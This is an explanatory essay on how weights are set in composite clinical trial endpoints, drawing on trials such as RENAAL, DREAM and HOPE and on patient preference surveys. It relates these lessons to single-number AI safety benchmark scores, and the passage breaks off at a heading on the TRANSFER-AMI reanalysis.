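# Prespecified and data-driven weights in composite trial endpoints, and what they imply for single-number AI safety scores

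## What a composite score is and where its weights come from

A composite score is a single number that combines several measurements under a stated rule. Medical researchers use composites to judge treatments that may affect several outcomes, such as death, stroke and admission to hospital. People who evaluate artificial intelligence use them to summarise how a model does on many tests. Both fields have to make single decisions, such as whether to approve a drug or release a model, from several results that may conflict. The combining rule can change that decision, largely through its weights, which are the numbers that set how much each result counts. No study seems to have fully compared how the two fields handle weights, so any lessons from one field for the other have to be inferred from two separate literatures.

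In a clinical trial, an endpoint is an outcome that researchers measure to judge a treatment. A composite endpoint combines several components into a single outcome. In the most common version, a patient reaches the endpoint by having any one of the listed events (Baracaldo-Santamaría, Feliciano-Alfonso and colleagues, 2023, *Making Sense of Composite Endpoints in Clinical Research*). Heart trials often use "major adverse cardiac events", which usually means cardiovascular death, a non-fatal heart attack or a non-fatal stroke. The main attraction is that more events allow a smaller and shorter trial. Other composites combine scores within each patient, as psychiatrists do when they add up symptom ratings in schizophrenia. Both kinds are composites in the wider sense, but *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, reserves the term "composite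 endpoint" for the any-one-event version and uses "multi-component endpoint" for combined scores.

Researchers randomly assign trial patients to treatment or control, so the two groups differ at the start only by chance. Chance can still produce a difference in outcomes at the end. A type I error is concluding that there is an effect when there is none. Researchers usually limit its probability to 1 in 20 for a difference in either direction, or 1 in 40 for a false finding of benefit. Every additional endpoint that could count as a success by itself raises the risk. With ten independent endpoints, each tested at the 1-in-40 level, the FDA puts the chance of at least one false finding of benefit at about 22%. Testing one composite once avoids this added risk, provided nobody picked it from several candidates after looking at the results.

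In an AI safety score, the components are benchmarks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines benchmarks and model evaluations as standardised tests of how AI systems perform on specific tasks, and notes that companies and governments rely partly on them in decisions about releasing models. A headline safety score is one number that summarises a model's results on several safety benchmarks. It is closer to the psychiatrist's combined rating than to the cardiologist's list of events, because it averages marks rather than counting events such as strokes.

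Most averages of this sort have the form

S = Σ wᵢxᵢ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

where xᵢ is the result on component i and wᵢ is its weight. A trial can use the same form. Nguyen Duc and Wolbers (2016), in *Weighted analysis of composite endpoints with simultaneous inference for flexible weight constraints*, let xᵢ be the difference between two randomised groups in the risk of event i. If the weights sum to one, S is an average risk difference. If each weight is the cost of an event, S is the expected difference in cost between the treatments.

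### Origin and timing

The weights in a composite score can come from value judgements, outside data or the study's own data. A value judgement might be somebody's view of how bad a stroke is compared with a death. *Expanding the use and interpretation of patient-centric cardiovascular clinical trial endpoints* (Reed and Gouda, 2025) lists two outside sources, published utility weights (ratings of health states from cost-effectiveness research) and each event's statistical association with mortality, alongside the more usual consensus of a small group of clinicians. A formula can also compute weights from the study's own data. For example, principal component analysis can choose the weights that make the composite vary as much as possible across the people or countries it scores.

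Weights also differ in when they are set. Prespecified weights are written down before anyone can see the results they will apply to, while post hoc weights are chosen by someone who has seen those results. Weights of any origin can be set at either time.

| Origin of the weights | Fixed before the results are seen | Fixed or changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Values | A panel of experts agrees on death 1.0, stroke 0.47 and heart attack 0.38, and the trial team writes these into its plan | Analysts apply severity weights to the GLOBAL LEADERS trial, whose main result is already public |
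| Outside data | The plan adopts one published set of utility weights | The team sees a disappointing result and switches to a different published set |
| The study's own data | The plan contains a formula: divide each component by its standard deviation across all patients | The team searches for the weights that separate the two groups most |

Only the GLOBAL LEADERS entry describes a real analysis. The panel's numbers are an example from Baracaldo-Santamaría and colleagues, and the remaining cells are constructed. GLOBAL LEADERS compared the anti-clotting drug ticagrelor alone with the usual two-drug treatment in patients receiving stents, and its original analysis showed no superiority. Hara's team later re-analysed the trial with a broader composite and five statistical methods. The first-event analysis, the win ratio (a method based on ranking outcomes) and the weighted analysis gave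 p-values of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.22. Two methods that count repeated events gave 0.020 and 0.028, below the usual threshold of 0.05. Hara's team was comparing methods openly, which is legitimate, but a sponsor free to choose a method after seeing all five results could have used either of the last two to announce a success.

People tend to forget the bottom left cell, where weights are both data-driven and prespecified. If the plan states the formula in full, nobody has a choice left to make, even though the weights are unknown until the data arrive. The statistical test may still have to account for the weights varying with the sample. In the top right cell, weights that express sincere clinical values are still post hoc if whoever chose them already knew which treatment they would favour.

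### Frequency as a weight

Every component of a composite has an implicit weight, which is its actual influence on the result, whatever weight the formula appears to give it. This is true even of the many composites that show no weights and that their users call unweighted.

The standard analysis of a composite endpoint measures the time from when a patient enters the trial to their first component event, of any type, and ignores later events. Reed and Gouda point out that a patient admitted to hospital with heart failure at three months therefore counts as worse off than one who dies at any later date. In RENAAL, a kidney trial that the FDA uses as an illustration, 52% of first events were doublings of the blood marker creatinine, 19% were end-stage kidney disease, and 29% were deaths. The 29% excludes deaths of patients whose creatinine had already doubled.

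A hazard is the rate at which events occur among patients still at risk, and a hazard ratio divides the treatment group's rate by the control group's, so a value below 1 favours the treatment. Ozga and Rauch (2019), in *Introducing a new estimator and test for the weighted all-cause hazard ratio*, start from the fact that the hazard of the composite is the sum of the hazards of its components. The composite hazard ratio is therefore an average of the component hazard ratios, each weighted in proportion to how common that event is in the control group. Ozga and Rauch write that equal weights leave frequent events "naturally up-weighted", and they consider equal weighting at least as arbitrary as weights chosen for clinical relevance.

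The DREAM trial gave rosiglitazone or placebo to people at high risk of type 2 diabetes, and its composite endpoint was new diabetes or death. Baracaldo-Santamaría and colleagues report that 306 patients on rosiglitazone and 686 on placebo had the composite outcome, in groups of about 2,635 each (hazard ratio 0.40). For diabetes alone, the counts were 280 and 658 (hazard ratio 0.38). Deaths were 30 and 33 (hazard ratio 0.91, confidence interval 0.55 to 1.49), so the trial gives no good evidence of an effect on mortality. Diabetes made up about 95% of the component events in the placebo group. Using event counts as a rough stand-in for hazards, we can weight each hazard ratio by its share of events, and 0.95 × 0.38 + 0.05 × 0.91 comes to about 0.41, very near the published composite. The 60% reduction in "diabetes or death" is therefore almost entirely a reduction in diabetes.

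Explicit weights would change the figure considerably. Suppose a panel judged twenty new cases of diabetes to be as bad as one death, and so gave diabetes a weight of 0.05. The same rough calculation then yields about 0.65. The frequency of each event still affects this result, because each weight multiplies a hazard. *Methods for analyzing recurrent and terminal events considering composite and competing endpoints* (Duoerkongjiang, Zapf and colleagues, 2026) also describes an approach that applies the weights to the logarithms of the estimated hazard ratios. With equal weights, each component would then count for half of the result, however rare the event, and DREAM would come out at about 0.59. That estimate would be noisier, because half of it would depend on 63 deaths.

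### Spread, overlap and number

An average of test scores has no events to count, and each test's implicit weight comes mostly from how widely its scores vary. Suppose a headline score is the plain average of two tests, and models range from 40 to 90 on the first and from 95 to 99 on the second. A model that leads another by five points on the first test will always have the higher average, because scores on the second differ by at most four points. If the scores are spread evenly over those ranges and the tests are unrelated, the first test accounts for more than 99% of the variance in the average, although its stated weight is 50%.

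Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, give the example of a university dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, weighting each one third. If publications have a variance of 7, the other two have a variance of 1, and all three are uncorrelated, publications account for seven ninths (78%) of the variance in the index and the others for one ninth each. (The paper prints 1/63 for the others, which is a slip, since the three shares must add up to one.) The dean can rescale all three to equal variance, but correlations between them can still make their influence unequal. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications, the squared correlation with the index is 0.66 for each of them and 0.23 for publications, because the index counts what teaching and administration have in common twice.

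Beauducel and Kock (2026), in *Purely analytic composites*, call these "unknown implicit weights" and propose using the inverse of the correlation matrix to make each component's relationship to the composite match its stated weight. This method works in their simulations, but it makes the intended weights data-driven, because the correlations come from the data. The adjusted weights can also be negative, in which case a better result on one component would lower the total score. Paruolo and colleagues likewise found that, for most of the indices they studied, no set of non-negative weights could give the components the importance that the developers had declared.

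The number of components of each type also affects the weights. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of how language models use software tools in financial tasks, averages nine metrics equally. Another language model judges six of them, so its judgments make up 67% of the score's weight, although nobody assigned them that share. Giving the six judged metrics and the other three equal weight as groups hardly changed the ranking of 13 models (a rank agreement of 0.974, where 1 means identical). Implicit weights are worth checking for, but they are not always a fault.

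Components with equal weights can contribute different amounts of random error to a composite score. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) examines a retired leaderboard that ranked language models by the plain average of six benchmarks. Among these, the mathematics test GSM8K has 1,319 questions and the general knowledge test MMLU has 14,042. Sampling error shrinks as the number of questions grows, so at similar accuracy GSM8K contributes about ten times as much sampling variance to the average as MMLU does.

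### What the units have to satisfy

The sum S = Σ wᵢxᵢ is meaningful only if all its components point the same way, so that a higher value is either always better or always worse. The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* tells developers to reverse any that do not. For example, a high refusal rate is good on a safety benchmark of dangerous requests but bad on one for over-refusal, which is an AI model's refusal of harmless requests. Averaging the two raw rates would give the highest score to a model that refuses everything.

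The steps on each scale must also be of equal size, so that a rise from 40 to 50 is worth the same as one from 80 to 90, and the weights must be rates of exchange. *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators* (Munda and Nardo, 2005) shows that in a weighted sum, the ratio of two weights can only mean how much of one component makes up for the loss of one unit of the other. The ratio cannot stand for "importance" in general, because it changes with the units. In the paper's example, one percentage point of protected species is worth 100 million euros of national income, so the ratio is 100 million. If income is measured per head instead, the equivalent might be 100 euros and the ratio 100, even though nobody values nature differently. In a trial, the ratio of death's weight to stroke's is the number of strokes treated as being as bad as one death.

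Putting every component on a common scale first does not remove the difficulty, because rescaling is itself a data-driven weighting rule, though developers seldom list it as one. The usual method, min-max, subtracts the lowest observed value and divides by the range, so that every component runs from 0 to 1. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) warns that this can widen the spread of a component whose values lie close together and so increase its effect. Applied to the two tests above, min-max makes one point on the second worth 12.5 points on the first. That may be right if the last few points represent serious failures, but it may also magnify noise. If the second test has 200 questions, a score of 97 has a standard error of about 1.2 points, which min-max stretches to 30% of the scale. The minimum and maximum also depend on which models are in the pool, so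 adding one weak model can change how much a point on one test is worth relative to the other for every model.

Even with sound units, a strength on one component of a weighted sum can offset a weakness on another, at the same rate however bad the weakness gets. Munda and Nardo give the example of an environmental index in which clean air can compensate for the loss of drinking water. Anyone who would reject that trade-off however clean the air became has a reason not to add the two together, whatever the weights.

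## Deciding whether outcomes belong in one endpoint

Trial designers accept trade-offs between unlike outcomes mainly because the most serious outcomes are rare. According to *Unstable Angina as a Component of Primary Composite Endpoints*, death rates have fallen so far that a heart trial with a single-outcome endpoint is likely to need an unreasonably large sample or a very long follow-up. Among the 604 cardiovascular trials in *Temporal trends in use of composite end points*, the share using composite endpoints rose from 18.8% in 1986–1990 to 83.0% in 2011–2015.

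Combining outcomes in one endpoint can greatly reduce the number of patients a trial needs. A trial's power, its chance of detecting an effect of a given size, depends more on the number of events than on the number of patients. By a standard formula, a trial needs about 630 events for 80% power to detect a 20% reduction in hazard. *Problems with use of composite end points in cardiovascular trials* (Ferreira-González, Busse and colleagues, 2007) reports median event rates among control patients in 46 heart trials. The median was 2.5% for the gravest components, death or a critical event, and 21.7% for the full composites. To see 630 events, a trial would need roughly 28,000 patients at the first rate but about 3,200 at the second.

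This saving depends on the treatment also reducing the added events. Suppose it cuts the most serious events by 20% and doesn't affect the rest. The composite hazard ratio, which is roughly the average of the components' hazard ratios weighted by frequency, is then about 0.98, and a trial would need more than 250,000 patients to detect it. Adding components that the treatment doesn't affect can therefore make a trial much less sensitive than one that counts only the most serious events.

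Dayan, Grant and colleagues (2024) note in *Composite end points and competing risks analysis* that a composite lets the trial team avoid choosing a single outcome, as well as the extra risk of error from running several tests.

### Conditions for combining

Baracaldo-Santamaría and colleagues give three conditions that make a composite easy to interpret, which they credit to Montori's team. The components should matter about equally to patients, occur about equally often, and respond to the treatment by similar proportions. The HOPE trial of ramipril, a blood-pressure drug, comes close to meeting all three. Its composite of heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death occurred in 651 patients (14%) on ramipril and 826 (17.8%) on placebo, and the relative risk was between 0.7 and 0.8 for every component. The DREAM trial's composite of diabetes or death meets none of the three conditions.

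Of the three conditions, similar importance among the components matters most. *Understanding the Use of Composite Endpoints in Clinical Trials* argues that if all the components are equally important, it does not matter how the benefit is spread among them, because a significant result must include a benefit on something important. The other two conditions mainly guard against a frequent, minor component producing the whole result.

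A composite can hide effects in opposite directions even when its components are equally important. One trial compared two anti-clotting drugs, bivalirudin and heparin, in patients receiving stents. Patients on heparin had fewer heart attacks but more major bleeds than patients on bivalirudin, and the composite showed no significant advantage for bivalirudin. A reader who saw only the composite might think the drugs interchangeable. An average can similarly hide an AI model's gain on one safety benchmark and loss on another.

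In its final guidance of October 2022, the FDA says a composite may be appropriate when several clinical outcomes are important and the treatment is expected to affect all of them. It sets no condition about how often the events occur. It accepts the result as a measure of overall clinical effect if the events have "reasonably similar clinical importance". If they do not, and the drug mainly affects the least important event, the composite does not accurately describe the benefit. The FDA does not forbid such composites, but it says examining the components is "always necessary". When an outcome such as death may be too rare to be the primary endpoint, the FDA suggests including it in the composite and also prespecifying it as a secondary endpoint, so that the trial can test it separately if the composite succeeds. All of this is advice, since "should" in FDA guidance marks a recommendation,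 not a legal requirement.

### Requiring success on every outcome

Sometimes a drug is of little use unless it improves two different things. The FDA's usual approach is to use co-primary endpoints, meaning the trial succeeds only if it demonstrates an effect on each. Migraine is its main example. The endpoints are freedom from headache two hours after the dose and freedom from the patient's most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea or sensitivity to light. Patients name that symptom before treatment, as a statistician explains in the FDA's *Guidance Recap Podcast*.

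Co-primary endpoints do not raise the risk of a type I error, because the trial must succeed on all of them, but they do reduce power. If a trial has an 80% chance of success on each of two independent endpoints, its chance of success on both is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. Getting back to 80% takes about 90% power on each, which requires more patients. With four such endpoints, the chance of success on all of them is 41%. Positive correlation between the outcomes reduces the loss. The FDA does not let sponsors compensate by raising the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.06 or 0.07, and it advises careful thought before using more than two co-primary endpoints.

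A responder rule applies a similar requirement to each patient. In trials of pancreatic islet cells for type 1 diabetes, for example, a responder can be defined as a patient who has both normal long-term blood sugar and no further episodes of low blood sugar. Rules can also be partly flexible. One standard for rheumatoid arthritis, set out in the FDA's 2017 draft of the guidance, requires a 20% improvement in both tender and swollen joints and in at least three of five other measures.

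Co-primary endpoints and responder rules can disagree. If a migraine drug clears the headache in half of patients and the nausea in the other half, both co-primary endpoints could succeed, but a responder rule that required both benefits would count no patient as a success. Unlike a weighted sum, neither method lets a large gain on one outcome make up for failure on another. The choice between them depends on whether patients need both benefits together, so the FDA treats it as more a clinical question than a statistical one. Responder rules also lose statistical power when the components tend not to improve in the same patients.

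If success on either of two outcomes would be enough, the team can test them separately under stricter thresholds. The FDA's example is a burn treatment that might speed up healing or reduce scarring. The simplest correction is to test each outcome at 0.025 instead of 0.05.

### Two ways to break down RENAAL

RENAAL compared losartan, another blood-pressure drug, with placebo in 1,513 people who had type 2 diabetes and kidney disease. *Effects of losartan on renal and cardiovascular outcomes* reports a mean treatment period of 3.4 years. The composite endpoint was the first occurrence of a doubling of creatinine, end-stage kidney disease (the need for dialysis or a transplant) or death. The 2017 draft of the FDA guidance printed the full counts, but the final version kept only the percentages of first events.

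| Outcome | Losartan (751 patients) | Placebo (762 patients) | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Composite** | 327 | 359 | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.97) |
| **First events only** | | | |
| Creatinine doubling | 162 | 198 | 0.75 |
| End-stage kidney disease | 64 | 65 | 0.93 |
| Death | 101 | 96 | 0.98 |
| **Any occurrence** | | | |
| Creatinine doubling | 162 | 198 | 0.75 (0.61 to 0.92) |
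| End-stage kidney disease | 147 | 194 | 0.71 (0.57 to 0.89) |
| Death | 158 | 155 | 1.02 (0.81 to 1.27) |

The first-event count shows almost no effect of losartan on end-stage kidney disease, with 64 cases on losartan and 65 on placebo. The count of all occurrences shows 47 fewer cases on losartan (147 against 194), with a hazard ratio of 0.71. The two counts differ because end-stage disease followed a doubling of creatinine in 83 patients on losartan and 129 on placebo, and the first-event count records these patients only under creatinine. Leaving out their end-stage disease removes 46 of the 47-case difference between the groups. Creatinine doubling has the same figures in both halves of the table because it was always the first event.

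Neither count is evidence that losartan reduced deaths, although the confidence interval includes anything from a 19% reduction to a 27% increase. Ferreira-González and colleagues give the example of a trial of irbesartan, a related drug, which had the same three components and a similar result. Compared with amlodipine, irbesartan reduced creatinine doubling by 39% and the composite by 24%, but deaths were 5% higher, with a confidence interval from 22% lower to 42% higher.

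Counting every occurrence also has problems. Patients who die cannot later develop end-stage kidney disease, so a drug that caused early deaths might appear to protect the kidneys. This problem, called a competing risk, is unlikely to explain much of the difference in RENAAL, where deaths were nearly equal between groups. In other trials, patients stop the study treatment after their first event and may switch to the comparison treatment. Later events are then weak evidence about the original treatment, and in its draft the FDA considered only the first-event analysis useful in such cases.

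The approved uses of losartan follow the individual components of the tr endpoints more closely than the composites. For diabetic kidney disease, NDC List's *FDA Label for Losartan Potassium* mentions creatinine doubling and end-stage disease but not death. In another trial, LIFE, losartan beat atenolol on a composite of death, heart attack and stroke, apparently because of an effect on stroke alone. The corresponding use on the label is to reduce the risk of stroke.

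The FDA also distinguishes between describing a component and claiming an effect on it. 2 Minute Medicine's *The RENAAL trial* reports p = 0.002 for end-stage kidney disease, but the FDA's table gave no p-values for the components, because the trial had not designated them as secondary endpoints or controlled for the extra tests. Under the final guidance, a team can examine the components without correction to understand its composite result, but it has to plan a test in advance and correct for multiple testing to claim a separate effect on one of them.

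### How often components differ

Ferreira-González and colleagues reviewed 114 heart trials published in six leading journals in 2002 and early 2003. Eleven clinicians sorted 72 outcomes into five grades of importance, from death down to minor events such as undefined angina. Of the 84 composites with enough data, 45 (54%) had moderate or large differences between components in both importance and treatment effect. Only 12 (14%) were fairly uniform in both. When the reviewers pooled the trials, treatments reduced deaths by 8%, major events by 15%, moderate events by 25% and minor events by 33%. Less important events were also more common, with a median control-group rate of 12.3% for moderate events and 3.3% for deaths.

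Some of the differences within individual trials must be due to chance, since the relative risk for a rare event can vary widely between small samples. The pooled figures are better evidence, because the estimate for death draws on 93 trials. The review also found that, among composites whose components differed in importance, 27 reached statistical significance, 20 of them only when moderate and minor events were included. Some loss of significance is inevitable when components are removed, because their events are removed too. However, the median risk reduction also rose, from 13% for the gravest events alone to 24% for the full composite, and greater power alone would not cause that.

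Later heart trials show a similar pattern. Shaikh, Ochani and colleagues (2020) examined 316 trials from 2011 to 2017 in *Contribution of individual components to composite end points*. In their model, effects on revascularisation (procedures to reopen or bypass blocked arteries) explained an additional 42 percentage points of the variation in composite effects, while effects on death explained an additional half a point. In the 63 trials in *Sample size requirement in trials that use the composite endpoint*, revascularisation had the highest event rate and the largest effect of any component.

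Revascularisation and hospital admission also depend on a doctor's decision, and knowing which treatment the patient received can influence that decision. In *Definition, reporting, and interpretation of composite outcomes in clinical trials* (2010), Cordoba, Schwartz and colleagues found that 20 of 40 trials combined death with hospital admission or with procedures that require admission, and that nine of those 20 were not blinded. They also cite an earlier survey in which composites containing outcomes that depend on a doctor's decision had 2.24 times the odds of a significant result (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.34).

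Reports often make these differences hard to see. Cordoba and colleagues judged the components to be of similar importance in only seven of their 40 trials, and possibly similar in another five. In 13 trials, the definition of the composite changed between the abstract, methods and results. In 16, the composite was significant but the most important component was not, and 11 of those 16 abstracts wrongly implied a benefit on that component. Some joined the components with "and", while others used a general phrase such as "major cardiovascular events". None of the 11 rows in a table from a rosuvastatin trial gave the number of cardiovascular deaths. Two reviewers tried to work out the number from the other rows and got 31 against 37 by one method and 12 against 12 by another.

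Many trial reports do not give results for every component. Ferreira-González and colleagues found complete component results in 68% of the trials they reviewed, and Shaikh and colleagues found them in about 80%. *Composite outcome measures in high-impact critical care randomised controlled trials* reports a figure of 65%. The samples come from different fields and journals, so they are poor evidence of any trend.

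### The case for an overall count

Cordoba and colleagues conclude that trials should generally avoid composites. Ferreira-González, Alonso-Coello and colleagues (2008), in *Composite Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, list two common arguments for them besides allowing smaller samples: they measure a treatment's net effect, and they avoid bias from competing risks. A patient who takes a drug is exposed to all its effects, so it is reasonable to ask how many people had any serious event, even if the drug prevents some kinds better than others. Leaving deaths out can also be worse than including them. If a trial counted only non-fatal strokes, a drug that killed frail patients early would prevent some of their later strokes and might look beneficial. Including death removes that advantage.

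In the critical care review, trials with composite endpoints reached statistical significance about as often as trials without them. This is some evidence against the suspicion that composites make positive results easy to obtain, but it is not good evidence for the gain in power they are supposed to provide.

An overall count is a poor measure of burden when it treats very unequal events as equal. Cordoba and colleagues describe a trial in which the drug significantly reduced the combined outcome of death or non-fatal heart attack but significantly increased deaths. Patients on the drug had fewer events overall, but calling that a lower burden requires deciding how many avoided heart attacks would justify an extra death. A composite can also hide a benefit. *Composite outcomes in randomized trials* (2003) covers 167 trials with 300,276 patients. In six trials, the result was significant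 for mortality but not for the composite. Sixty showed the opposite pattern, which is unsurprising in trials too small to study deaths alone.

Defenders and critics can agree that reports should show every component. The FDA's final guidance recommends including each component's results in study reports, as does a 2022 extension of CONSORT, the main reporting standard for trials. A further extension, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, says these results should preferably appear in the main text rather than a supplement. Cordoba and colleagues ask for confidence intervals and for all events, not only first ones. Ideally, they would like a table with a row for every possible combination of events, which means 31 rows for five components. RENAAL would need only seven rows, and readers could see how many patients had a doubling of creatinine,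 went on to end-stage kidney disease and then died.

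## Setting weights before the trial

When the components of a composite differ in importance, a trial team can give each one a weight before the trial starts. On the usual scale, death has a weight of 1 and a stroke might have 0.5. The weights are value judgments, so the team has to get them from people, and they depend on whom the team asks and how.

### Asking people for weights

Many teams set weights with a Delphi panel, a group of experts who answer a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again over several rounds. *Development of a percutaneous coronary intervention patient level composite measure* describes a panel that built a score for a registry of percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI), a procedure that reopens a blocked heart artery, usually with a stent. In the third round, seven panelists reviewed the median weights from the second round and the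 scores of some example patients, and five voted to leave death within 30 days out of the score. In the final weights, a new clot in the stent had the largest weight (23%) and new heart failure the smallest (7%). This score was for a registry rather than a trial, but it shows how much a small panel can decide, since death would have stayed in the score if two of those five people had voted the other way.

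Surveys can reach many more people. The simplest ask respondents to rate each event on a scale, or to divide a fixed number of points among the events. In one American survey, 785 patients at a heart clinic and 164 heart trial authors each divided 25 points among five events. *Are component endpoints equal?* (Vaanholt, Kok and colleagues, 2018) cites this survey as evidence that patients and trialists hold different values. The table shows each group's average points for an event divided by its average points for death.

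| Event | Patients | Trial authors |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Heart attack | 1.12 | 0.63 |
| Stroke | 1.08 | 0.53 |
| Revascularisation | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Hospital admission for angina | 0.28 | 0.13 |

Both groups rated revascularisation and admission as much less serious than death. They disagreed about heart attack and stroke, which patients rated slightly worse than death and trialists rated little more than half as bad. This difference could change a decision about a drug. Suppose a drug prevents ten strokes per thousand patients but causes seven deaths. The prevented strokes are equivalent to 10.8 deaths at the patients' weight, which makes the drug beneficial overall, but only 5.3 at the trialists' weight, which makes it harmful.

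The patients also disagreed among themselves. At least a quarter of them gave death 12% of their points or less, and at least a quarter gave it 40% or more. Patients under 45 gave a stroke 0.41 times the weight of a death, while the 39 patients aged 85 or over gave it 3.64 times the weight.

Reed and Gouda point out that the results of a points exercise depend on which events are on the list, and that people rarely do anything like it in daily life. Best-worst scaling is easier for respondents, who see several short lists of events and choose the best and worst on each. The researchers then calculate the weights from these choices.

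Vaanholt and colleagues used this method with 160 Dutch patients who had just had PCI or bypass surgery, 147 of whom gave usable answers. Each patient saw six lists of four outcomes, drawn from a set of eight. A disabling stroke had a weight of 1.209, death 1.000 and a disabling heart attack 0.726. The weights were much lower for a repeat bypass operation (0.119), a heart attack with full recovery (0.027), a stroke whose symptoms passed within a day (0.017) and a repeat PCI (0.008).

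Readers can recompute these weights from the published counts. An outcome's weight is the square root of its ratio of "worst" to "best" choices, divided by the same figure for death. Disabling stroke had 339 "worst" choices and 3 "best", and death had 309 and 4, so the weight of disabling stroke is √(339/3) ÷ √(309/4) = 1.21. This formula reproduces every published weight except the one for recurrent angina, which comes to 0.04 instead of the printed 0.300. The printed figure is probably an error, since the patients' choices implied that angina was less serious than a repeat bypass.

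The stroke weight is also sensitive to small changes in patients' choices. If patients had chosen death as the best outcome on a list three times instead of four, the weight would have been 1.05. The ranking of stroke as worse than death has better support. When asked directly, 85 of the 160 patients said avoiding a disabling stroke was more important than avoiding death, and 26 said the opposite.

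The weights depend heavily on how a survey describes each event. In the Dutch study a disabling stroke weighed about 70 times as much as a brief one, so a survey that asks only about "stroke" will get different answers from people who imagine different strokes. Trials have the same problem if they record every stroke as one type of event.

Researchers also have to choose how to turn survey results into weights. In *A patient-centered composite endpoint weighting technique for orthopaedic trauma research*, Udogwu, Howe and colleagues (2019) surveyed 396 patients who had had fracture surgery. They estimated a utility for each outcome, with perfect health at 0, a superficial infection at −3.29, a deep infection at −5.69 and death at −8.91. In their formula, an outcome's weight is the estimated chance that a patient asked to pick the least bad outcome in the composite would pick a different one.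 For a composite of three outcomes, the weights were 0.93 for deep infection, 0.88 for problems with bone healing and 0.20 for superficial infection.

This formula gives the most serious outcomes similar weights, because hardly anyone would pick any of them as the least bad. If the composite also included death, death would have a weight of 0.997 and deep infection would still have a weight of 0.93. One death would then count as much as about 1.08 deep infections, which is hard to believe of patients who consider death so much worse than everything else.

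In a discrete choice experiment, people choose between treatments that differ in several ways. *Patient preferences for stroke prevention treatments in atrial fibrillation in Asia* described each treatment by six attributes, four of which were the risks of fatal, severely disabling, mildly or moderately disabling, and non-disabling events. If people will accept two extra percentage points of risk of an event to avoid one extra point of risk of death, that event has a weight of 0.5 relative to death.

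Reed and Gouda warn that researchers can influence the weights by choosing how widely each risk varies. Suppose stroke is half as bad as death, but the experiment varies the risk of stroke from 0 to 10% and the risk of death from 0 to 2%. Across those ranges, stroke will seem two and a half times as important as death. Comparing the effect of a one-percentage-point change in each risk corrects this. The method is also limited to about four to seven attributes, and some trials have more types of event than that.

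### Whose values should count

Trialists can ask clinicians for weights because clinicians know what usually follows each event, or ask patients because they live with the consequences. Reed and Gouda note that relying on clinicians may be paternalistic. They describe a study of coronary procedures in which doctors ranked death during the procedure first and long-term survival second, while patients ranked kidney failure requiring dialysis first and long-term survival tenth.

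Patients and professionals do not always disagree so sharply. In *Iranian general populations' and health care providers' preferences for benefits and harms*, 172 health care providers and 913 members of the public judged 13 outcomes related to statin treatment. Both groups ranked severe stroke first, severe heart attack second and cancer third. But death was not on the list, so the survey could not have revealed the disagreement that mattered most in the American survey.

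Experiencing an event may change people's values less than one might expect. Udogwu and colleagues compared patients who had experienced a complication with those who had not, and found significant differences in only seven of 72 comparisons, where about four would be expected by chance. But some of the groups were tiny; only three patients had lost a leg above the knee.

Clinicians can supply the facts about each event, such as how often people recover from it, and patients can then judge how bad the event would be. This also helps with double counting. Reed and Gouda note that clinicians who weigh a stroke naturally include the chance that the patient will die of it. If the trial also counts that death separately, the composite includes part of the harm twice.

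A trial has to reach one conclusion even when patients disagree about the weights, so the team must choose one set in advance for the main test. Reed and Gouda suggest running separate analyses with patients' and clinicians' weights, which would show where the two groups would judge the same treatment differently. In a conference talk, *Weighted Composite Endpoints Approach*, Barnhart (2026) proposed a web page where people could enter their own weights and see the trial's results recalculated. Either approach could help with individual decisions.

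### The weighted composite endpoint

The weighted composite endpoint gives every patient a score that starts at 1.0 and falls with each event. Westerhout and Bakal (2015), in *Novel approaches to composite endpoints in clinical trials*, describe it with weights from experienced clinician-investigators: 1.0 for death, 0.5 for cardiogenic shock (when the heart suddenly cannot pump enough blood), 0.3 for heart failure and 0.2 for reinfarction, meaning another heart attack. An event with weight w removes that share of whatever score remains:

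new score = old score × (1 − w)

A patient who has a reinfarction and then heart failure goes through these steps:

1. The patient starts at 1.0.
2. The reinfarction removes 20%, leaving 1 × 0.8 = 0.8.
3. The heart failure removes 30% of that, leaving 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

The same two events in the other order also leave 0.56, and a later death would reduce the score to zero. The rule is easy to get wrong. In one example, Westerhout and Bakal lower a patient's score from 0.5 to 0.1 after a reinfarction, which has a weight of 0.2. They multiplied by the weight when they should have multiplied by 0.8 to get 0.4. Reed and Gouda make the same mistake when they describe the method.

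If every patient is followed to the end, the result for a treatment group is its average score. Suppose that in a group of ten, one patient dies, one ends at 0.56 and eight have no events. The average is 0.856, which is equivalent to 1.44 deaths among the ten. Plotted over time, the average looks like an ordinary survival curve. When some patients leave early, the analysis weights each remaining patient by their score, so a patient at 0.56 counts as 0.56 of a person still at risk. If every weight were 1, a patient's first event would reduce their score to zero, and the method would become the standard first-event analysis.

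Multiplying the scores adds a value judgement that is not visible in the weights. If disabling stroke has a weight of 0.83, a patient who has had one is left with a score of 0.17, so that patient's death removes only 0.17, compared with 1.0 for a patient with no earlier events. The method also cannot handle outcomes rated worse than death. At the Dutch patients' weight of 1.209, a disabling stroke would leave a score below zero.

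Ozga and Rauch (2022), in *Weighted composite time to event endpoints with recurrent events*, point out a more basic problem, which is that the method's inventors never defined its estimand, the exact quantity an analysis is meant to estimate. The method produces curves and a p-value, but without an estimand nobody can state precisely what hypothesis the p-value tests. Duoerkongjiang and colleagues call the method "not suitable" for this reason.

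Later work has supplied some of what was missing. *The empirical estimate of the survival and variance* (2023) measures the treatment effect as the difference in average score between the groups, with a confidence interval. Barnhart has proposed an underlying model in which the weights and the probability of each event together determine the score. In May 2026, she still listed a method for comparing two whole curves as future work.

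### The TRANSFER-AMI reanalysis

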